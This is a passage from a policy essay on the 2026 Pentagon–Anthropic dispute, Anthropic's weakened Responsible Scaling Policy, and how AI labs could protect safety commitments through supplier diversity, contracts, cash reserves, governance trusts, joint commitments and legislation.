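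The February ultimatum mixed several of these cases. Hegseth could legitimately threaten to buy elsewhere, and the D.C. Circuit later upheld one version of the ban on using Claude in work for the Pentagon. But he had no right to threaten Anthropic's unrelated business. Because he combined all the threats in one demand, it was hard to tell how much of the pressure was legitimate.

### The case for state leverage

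None of this settles how much power a government should have over frontier labs. The best argument for giving it a lot rests on four premises: elected governments should decide how to use military force, a vendor's limits can work as a veto, labs are powerful but answer to few people, and the government may need control of the same suppliers to enforce safety rules.

The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) gives the institute's view that officials who answer to voters, not companies seeking a profit, should set the terms of war. Otherwise, company executives whom voters can't remove would decide which lawful operations the military may carry out with a tool it depends on.

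Anthropic agreed with much of this. Dario Amodei wrote in his public statement of February 26 that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions". But the right to decide how to fight doesn't include the right to force any company to help. Voters also elect Congress, which has not required AI companies to sell to the military without limits. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, written before the order, argued that openly forcing the company under the Defense Production Act would be less bad than the designation, because officials would then have to look authoritarian in public. The post called this "the system functioning as intended". The weakness of relying on Congress is that it can act too slowly in a war.

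The claim that Anthropic had a veto was strongest while Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks. If replacing Claude took six months, Anthropic could have stopped operations that depended on it during that time by refusing. According to the Pentagon, Anthropic also wanted officials to call the company in real time for exceptions.

But a vendor has a veto only if the buyer can't go elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't shut Claude off or see what the Pentagon was doing with it, and the company had promised to help with a transition. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the order. *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* adds that a military that can't accept such limits shouldn't sign contracts containing them. The premise would be much stronger if every leading lab refused the same use, or if the models did. With so few labs, that could happen. Even then, the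 Pentagon could pay for a second supplier or a model of its own, which would reduce its dependence without punishing anyone.

The premise about unaccountable labs has a precedent in John Stuart Mill. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill, unlike most earlier philosophers, thought that private institutions could coerce people as effectively as governments do. He wrote that excluding someone from earning a living could be as effective as prison. A company whose model millions of people rely on could have this kind of power, and Anthropic's founders hold shares that make them very hard to replace.

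The best reply comes from John Locke, who argued that rulers are more dangerous oppressors than ordinary people because they can organize force. Pressure through suppliers also moves some of a lab's power to an official, who may use it in secret, without making that power accountable. A president who controlled a compliant lab would have the lab's power as well as the state's. Published rules, audits and lawsuits would do more to make labs answer for what they do.

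The strongest premise is probably that a government may someday need to stop a reckless lab from training a dangerous model, and that the quickest way would be through the lab's chip and cloud suppliers. If courts and legislatures barred the government from acting through those suppliers in order to protect responsible labs, they would also protect reckless ones. A rule that forbade officials from ever contacting a cloud provider about a customer would therefore be a bad one.

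However, Congress could create a power over suppliers that is limited to safety, applies to every lab above some level of risk, and lets a judge review each use. The five tests would allow that, but they would not allow the government to use the same power to win a contract dispute. Abuse can also make a government lose support for a power it may need later. One example is *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic*, which goes too far in arguing that merely considering the designation was reason enough to repeal the supply chain law, however useful the law was against foreign companies like Huawei. Limiting the power to safety doesn't settle the question, because an administration willing to abuse a broad power might also abuse a narrow one. How much that matters depends on whether a reckless lab or a vindictive official is the greater danger, and nobody can estimate either very well.

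### Did the labs invite this?

Some critics think frontier labs brought state control on themselves. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap* argues that Anthropic and other labs spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and calling for controls on its spread. If AI is that powerful, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a company does. In this view, the labs expected governments to accept that AI was dangerous and leave the labs in charge of it, but the Pentagon could agree about the danger and still refuse to leave them in charge.

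This is a good objection to anyone who thinks labs should govern themselves. A company can't consistently claim that its product might cause a catastrophe and that the public should have no say in it. But Amodei had asked for more government control over dangerous models, so the objection doesn't fit Anthropic very well.

The warnings also don't justify what the Pentagon demanded. If a chemical company warns that its product can explode, the government has a reason to regulate everyone who makes or handles the chemical, but not to insist that the company sell it to the army without a safety valve. The Pentagon hadn't accepted the warnings either. Hegseth's January memorandum on AI had a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California.

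The danger could equally be a reason to keep any single party, including the government, from controlling AI. The Takshashila Institution cites the technology writer Ben Thompson, who thinks so many people have an incentive to build competing models that no small group can stay in control. He concludes that open development is safer than controlled access. Someone who agrees with him about the labs therefore has little reason to want the Pentagon in control instead.

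If governments treat a lab's warnings as grounds for taking control of it, labs will have a reason to say less about the dangers they find. The public and regulators would then know less about the risks.

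## Ways to make safety commitments withstand pressure

A test that separates coercion from regulation doesn't restrain an official who ignores it. A lab that wants to keep a safety commitment has to prepare before anyone threatens it, and some of the best preparations depend on other labs or on legislators. A good preparation stops the coercer the lab faces, takes effect before the lab has to give in, and sacrifices less than the commitment is worth. It also shouldn't help a reckless lab escape a legitimate safety rule.

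### Several suppliers

The obvious precaution is to rent computing from several companies. Suppose a lab uses three cloud providers, and each has a 30 percent chance of dropping it in the next year. If they decide independently, the chance that all three drop it is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7 percent.

If one government order would move all three, the chance is 30 percent, and the lab gains nothing by adding the second and third.

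Most real cases probably lie somewhere between these. Let c be the chance of an order that every supplier obeys, and q the chance that a given supplier leaves for its own reasons if no such order comes. With n suppliers,

chance of losing them all = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a shared cause makes all of a lab's suppliers leave, and that otherwise each supplier has an independent 22 percent chance of leaving. Each supplier then has about a 30 percent chance of leaving overall, and a lab with three suppliers has an 11 percent chance of losing them all. A fourth supplier lowers that chance only to 10.2 percent, and adding more can't bring it below 10 percent.

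Having more suppliers also makes some disruption more likely. With three independent suppliers, the chance of losing at least one is 66 percent. But a lab can survive losing a third of its computing much more easily than losing all of it.

Anthropic already rents compute from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and its models run on three companies' chips. Kahn reports that it also has deals with two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda. Nscale is based in London, so it is less exposed to the Pentagon than Amazon is, but it relies on Nvidia's chips, and the United States controls their export. To reduce c, a lab needs suppliers that either have no Pentagon business or answer to another government, and few of those could replace a main provider.

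Keeping a fifth of its computing in reserve would cost Anthropic roughly $14 billion a year, judging by its expected payments for the next 12 months, although it could use the reserve for research in the meantime. Its engineers also have to adapt each model to each kind of chip. The lab would get decent protection against a single provider within weeks or months, but little against the federal government. This wouldn't weaken regulation, because a safety law applies to the lab wherever it rents its computers.

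### Contracts with suppliers and customers

A contract can change a supplier's calculation. In the earlier example, a supplier earned 10 a year from the government and 3 from the lab, so it should have dropped the lab once the chance of enforcement passed 30 percent. If dropping the lab also meant paying it 4 in damages, the supplier should leave only when

10p > 3 + 4, or p > 70 percent.

The contract also has to give the supplier fewer grounds for dropping the lab than Amazon had under its terms for dropping WikiLeaks and Parler. A lab could ask its supplier to agree to keep serving it until a court or a legally binding written order requires it to stop, and to report any informal request from an official unless the law forbids that. The supplier could then cut the lab off to comply with a valid safety order, but not because of a phone call from the Pentagon. The clause is therefore one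 of the few protections that separate coercion from regulation fairly cleanly.

A notice period gives the lab time to go to court. The 90 days in SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic would have been enough to get Judge Rita Lin's injunction, but not a decision from the D.C. Circuit, which took 200 days. A year's notice would have covered both rulings, but fully replacing Amazon or Google would take longer than a year.

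Anthropic's largest cloud contracts give suppliers another reason to keep serving it. Anthropic owes them minimum payments, but *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that it pays only as they deliver, so a supplier that stopped delivering would stop getting paid. Suppliers will want something in return for stronger guarantees, such as a higher price or a longer commitment from the lab. A longer commitment leaves the lab more exposed if its own customers leave.

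Anthropic has been trying to keep those customers too. Kahn reports that it offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year deals with minimum spending that they can't cancel. At the end of June it had about $10.8 billion in contracted future revenue, less than three months of sales at that quarter's pace, so most of its business could still leave quickly.

Contracts protect a lab less well when the government is the customer. Trope explains in *When Deft Hands Are Needed* that under ordinary procurement rules, a contractor usually has to keep working while a dispute is pending. Commercial contracts seldom require this. A lab that believed the Pentagon had violated one of its limits might therefore have to keep supplying the model for months or breach the contract. Stopping work would also hurt the lab's performance record, which officials consult when they award later contracts. Some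 military AI deals use a more flexible kind of agreement that is generally exempt from these rules, and a lab could try to negotiate a right to stop work under one.

A lab can also finish its current contract and decline the next one. More than 3,000 Google employees objected to Project Maven, which used AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google kept working on the project but didn't seek a follow-on contract, and over the next three years it won other work from defense and intelligence agencies. A lab can keep a limit this way with little loss if officials accept it. Anthropic similarly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, but Hegseth still designated the company a supply chain risk.

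### Cash and owned data centers

Cash lets a lab keep refusing a demand while it loses customers. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected to net about $117 billion from its public offering and a simultaneous private share sale. With the cash, investments and credit it already had in September, the total is about $264 billion.

If a boycott cut Anthropic's annual revenue in half, from $68 billion to $34 billion, the $69.8 billion it expects to pay toward its commitments over 12 months would exceed its revenue by about $36 billion. Its money would cover that gap for about seven years. The true figure is lower, because this estimate leaves out salaries and other costs, and the commitments will grow. But the courts needed only six or seven months, so Anthropic could afford to wait for a ruling. A lab with a few months' cash might have to settle before the court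 ruled.

Cash a lab already has is also safer than promised financing, because the investor can no longer delay it. Google bought about $10 billion of Anthropic's stock, which reduced its conditional promise of further financing from $20 billion to $10 billion. Google can still delay the remaining $10 billion.

A lab that holds cash in reserve has to sell shares or leave money idle that it could spend on computing. The reserve can also weaken legitimate regulation a little, because a lab that can survive a boycott can also ignore a small fine. Legislators can deal with this by tying fines to revenue.

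Owning data centers would take much longer. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The company plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). A gigawatt of AI data center capacity costs roughly $50 billion including chips, so all the money from the share sales would buy a little over two gigawatts, not much more than OpenAI was using in late 2025.

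A lab that owns its data centers doesn't need a cloud provider, which an official could threaten. The official would have to act against the lab directly, and a lab can challenge a direct order more easily than a cloud company's unexplained decision to drop it as a customer. But the lab would still need outside suppliers for chips and electricity, and owning its data centers would not have helped Anthropic against the Commerce Department's letter in June.

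### Charters, trusts and foundations

Corporate governance can protect a safety commitment from investor pressure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a duty to weigh its mission against profit. That duty legally protects them if they keep a commitment that loses money, but doesn't oblige them to keep it. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty, and in a listed company they need at least $2 million of stock or 2 percent of the company, whichever is less.

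Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors. On most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors, the founders' special shares carry 50.1 percent of the votes.

The trust is less independent of the founders than of the investors. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the founders and employees together can overrule it. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) pointed out that the agreement that sets up the trust was not public before the offering. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell how someone might dissolve the trust.

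OpenAI's nonprofit foundation has held about a quarter of the company since October 2025 and can appoint and remove its directors. OpenAI also promised the attorneys general of Delaware and California that on safety and security matters its directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits. This gives state officials, who don't work for the president, a way to hold the company to that commitment, but it could also let them pressure the company themselves.

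These devices cost little to run and let a board refuse an investor's demand the same day, but a lab can't easily add them during a crisis. They don't interfere with regulation, but they offer little protection against a government, because a boycott hurts a lab's mission as well as its profits, and honest trustees might decide that giving in would do less harm than resisting. OpenAI's board had full legal control in 2023 but still backed down when staff threatened to leave.

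### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

On February 24, 2026, the day Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum, the company weakened one of its best-known safety commitments. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had set the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

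Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that promise. Anthropic would no longer commit to unilaterally delaying potentially dangerous research if it believed it had no significant lead over a competitor, according to Cravath's *AI Industry Developments Newsletter* (2026). The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also requires Anthropic to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases.

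Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. The capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer easily argue that the risk was low, but the results didn't prove that the risk was high. The company also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate" and said that one lab might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone, such as protection against the most capable foreign hackers. RAND thinks that this protection would probably require help from the national security community. A lab that needs the government's help to keep a commitment is in a weak position to resist government pressure.

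Competition seems to have been the main outside pressure. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider, quoted by Firstpost. These are Anthropic's own explanations, and a company might rather blame its rivals than admit that it wanted to grow faster. But they fit the new policy, which makes the decision to delay depend on the company's lead.

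There is no public evidence that the Pentagon caused the change, despite the date. The dispute was about the Pentagon using Claude for more purposes, not about pausing the development of future models. Anthropic published a new policy, a list of safety goals and a long risk report together, and it could hardly have written them in response to a meeting that day. Two days later it refused the Pentagon's demand. The talks had been going on since the fall, so they may have had some influence, which emails or dated drafts could show. On present evidence, the commitment seems to have given way to competition and a discouraging political climate, without any official threatening the company.

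Many outsiders nevertheless thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some concluded that labs' safety commitments were worthless. In Anthropic's defense, a promise a lab can keep may do more good than a stricter one it would abandon when it mattered. But an official who sees a lab drop one commitment has less reason to believe it will defend another, and may push harder.

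More suppliers or cash would not have saved Anthropic's pause commitment, and the company's board and trust didn't prevent the change. A lab could make its policy harder to weaken by requiring the trustees' consent and a delay of, say, six months before any change that loosens it. The delay would give staff and the public time to object, but it would also stop the lab from quickly correcting a rule that turns out to be foolish. That is a real drawback when the technology changes this fast. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May.

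The revised policy may soon be tested. Rijo reports that Anthropic told investors in November that its own estimates suggested it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress.

### Joint commitments and antitrust law

If labs drop commitments because their rivals won't match them, they could promise to act together. In the two-lab game, both labs do better when both keep their commitments than when both yield, but neither can trust the other to keep them. A binding agreement would solve that problem.

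An agreement between labs to slow down might also be illegal. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together so that safety work could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Less than a week later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued all four companies. They argue that an agreement to slow progress makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

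The subscribers accept that each lab may slow down by itself. They also don't object to labs asking the government for regulation, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. That may be its main weakness, because the Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade, and praising a rival's essay isn't obviously a promise to do what it says. The case would become stronger if the labs slowed down at the same time. Antitrust plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, so even a moderate chance of losing the case would make a lab careful.

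Older cases suggest that good intentions wouldn't protect such an agreement in court. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, although the society argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings. In 1990 it ruled against about 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city paid them more. That case resembles a group of labs refusing to sell to the Pentagon until it accepts their limits. The labs could argue that they wanted a restriction on use, not more money. That difference is meaningful, but they would still be taking a serious legal risk.

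Amodei had anticipated this problem in his essay and asked the government to mediate talks between labs "or at least enable" them. Sam Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for a waiver. Some senators tried to add an antitrust exemption for AI to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The Trump administration called the companies' request for an exemption "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

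Some people outside the administration share this suspicion. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the lawyer Miller, argues that labs already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, a 1984 law lets companies register joint research with the government, which limits what successful antitrust plaintiffs can recover to their actual losses.

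A broad antitrust exemption would be dangerous, as critics argue, because labs that could agree on how fast to release models could also quietly keep prices up. If Anthropic could then charge 5 percent more without losing customers, it would gain about $3.4 billion a year at its third-quarter rate of revenue. Agreeing on how to test models for dangerous knowledge of biology carries much less of that risk and probably doesn't need an exemption.

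A waiver would also do little when the government is the coercer, as in the Pentagon's dispute. If officials can withdraw the waiver, they have another way to threaten a lab. A statutory safe harbor, with fixed conditions applied by a judge, would be safer for the labs. It should cover published safety standards but not secret agreements, and it shouldn't let labs jointly refuse a test that the law requires.

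### The same limits for every vendor or buyer

Congress can set limits that the labs can't safely agree on among themselves. If a statute barred all AI companies from selling models for a certain use, no lab could win business by allowing that use, and the Pentagon would have no willing rival to turn to.

Legislators could instead restrict the buyer. If Congress had barred the military from using AI to kill people without human approval, the "all lawful uses" term would have excluded fully autonomous killing. Anthropic would not have needed its own clause, and Hegseth couldn't have removed the limit by rewriting department policy. Congress has taken a small step in this direction. The defense act for 2025 made it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action when a president orders the use of nuclear weapons.

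Legislation is the best answer to the objection that companies shouldn't decide how the military fights, because elected legislators would set the limit. But passing a law is slow, the president can veto the bill, and a later Congress can repeal the law. A uniform rule would also spread any mistake to every lab at once, whereas people can compare the results when labs have different policies.

State laws provide a weaker version. Under SB 53, a California law passed in 2025, large AI developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A lab that secretly ignored its framework under pressure would break the law, but it can weaken the framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about that much every eight minutes.

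Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei has again proposed federal regulations for all frontier labs and that the proposals have met "a chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

The company has also drafted a bill that would let the government block a model only if it risked more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic pitches Congress on when Washington could block a frontier AI model* (2026), which cites Politico. The same thresholds appear in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

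24/7 Wall St. argues that this threshold would make it nearly impossible for the government to act before any harm occurred, which seems too strong. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malicious software released in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, so officials could plausibly argue that a model that is excellent at hacking could cause $1 billion in damage. Much would depend on how likely the damage had to be. If a 1 percent chance were enough, the threshold would hardly restrain officials, but if they had to show that the damage was more likely than not, they might have to approve a very dangerous model. A written threshold would still improve on the unexplained letter of June 12, but Congress should be wary of letting a lab choose the number.

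### Narrower supply chain laws

Congress could also change the laws that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The most important change would be to the definition of a supply chain risk in Section 4713. CCIA reports that the D.C. Circuit's majority took "manipulate" in that definition to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something. Congress could specify that the act must be deceptive or hostile, which Judge Henderson thought the statute already implied.

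The Pentagon would still need a way to keep an unsuitable model out of its contractors' work. Congress could give it a separate power to exclude a product because of the vendor's terms, without calling the vendor a security risk. An agency would then have no reason to stretch a sabotage law to cover a contract dispute. The amendment could also require notice before an exclusion takes effect, except in a documented emergency, and a written explanation of why milder measures would fail.

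No statute authorized the February 27 order, so changing the definition of a supply chain risk would not stop another order like it. A better protection would be to bar agencies from rewarding or punishing a contractor for its unrelated business with a lab, and to let contractors and labs that lose money recover damages. Agencies could still refuse to do business with users of a dangerous product if Congress had authorized them to.

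Proving a violation would remain difficult if officials said nothing in public. European law offers one solution. A 1996 regulation forbids European companies to obey certain American sanctions. In 2021 the European Union's highest court ruled in a case about a German telephone company that had ended its contracts with an Iranian bank. It held that if the evidence suggests a company ended a contract because of the sanctions, the company has to prove that it had another reason. An American statute could similarly require an agency to explain why a contractor that works with a disfavored lab suddenly stopped winning contracts.

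These amendments would probably take a year or more to pass, and a president who wanted to keep the leverage could veto them. Once in force, they could help a lab get an injunction within weeks. They would also slow officials' response to a real saboteur, which is why the emergency exception is important.

### Foreign law as an anchor

A lab could point to a foreign law that requires it to keep a commitment. The European Union's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission can fine them up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. At its third-quarter revenue pace, Anthropic could owe up to about $2 billion. A lab could believably tell an American official that it can't drop a safeguard without risking that fine.

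The excuse would not have worked in February, because the AI Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Act also covers only what a lab offers in Europe, so a lab could keep a safeguard there and remove it from a separate version for the Pentagon. Relying on the Act works best for safeguards that are expensive to maintain in one version and not another, such as protection against the theft of a model's weights.

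European attempts to resist American sanctions are discouraging. In 2018 the European Union extended its 1996 regulation, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, to cover the new sanctions on Iran. The French oil company Total left Iran anyway, and SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks. Large companies feared losing access to the United States more than a European penalty. An American lab, with its staff and most of its computers in the United States, would probably make the same choice.

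Relying on foreign law to enforce safety commitments also gives another government a way to coerce the lab. A European official could threaten to fine the lab unless it did something unrelated to safety, and the lab might face contradictory orders from two governments. This approach therefore makes most sense for commitments that the lab, its customers and several governments already support.

The table compares the arrangements. The times assume that a lab or legislature starts from nothing.

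| Arrangement | Coercer it works best against | Time to take effect | Main cost | Does it block legitimate regulation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several clouds and chip types | A single cloud provider | Weeks or months for a slice of capacity | Spare capacity and extra engineering | No |
| Notice periods and damages in supplier contracts | A provider, including one under informal government pressure | As soon as both sides sign | Higher prices or longer commitments | No, if binding legal orders are exempt |
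| Long-term customer contracts | Anyone who organizes a boycott | Months | Discounts | No |
| Cash reserves | Anyone who threatens revenue or funding | Months to raise, then immediate | More shares sold, money left idle | Slightly, if fines are small |
| Owned data centers | A cloud provider | Years | About $50 billion per gigawatt | No |
| Benefit charter, trust or foundation | Investors | Months | Possibly a lower share price | No |
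| Delay before a lab can weaken its own policy | Competitors, and the lab's own change of mind | As soon as the board adopts it | Slower correction of bad rules | No |
| Joint commitment by several labs | Competitors, and a buyer that plays labs against each other | Months | Lawsuits and a risk of price-fixing | It could, if labs jointly refuse a lawful test |
| Statute that limits every vendor or buyer | Competitors and federal agencies | Years | The same mistake for every lab | No, it is regulation |
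| Narrower supply chain laws | Federal agencies | A year or more, then weeks in court | Slower action against real saboteurs | Slightly |
| Foreign safety law | Competitors, and sometimes an agency with a civilian demand | Years, or immediate where a law exists | Fines and a second government with leverage | It could conflict with American rules |
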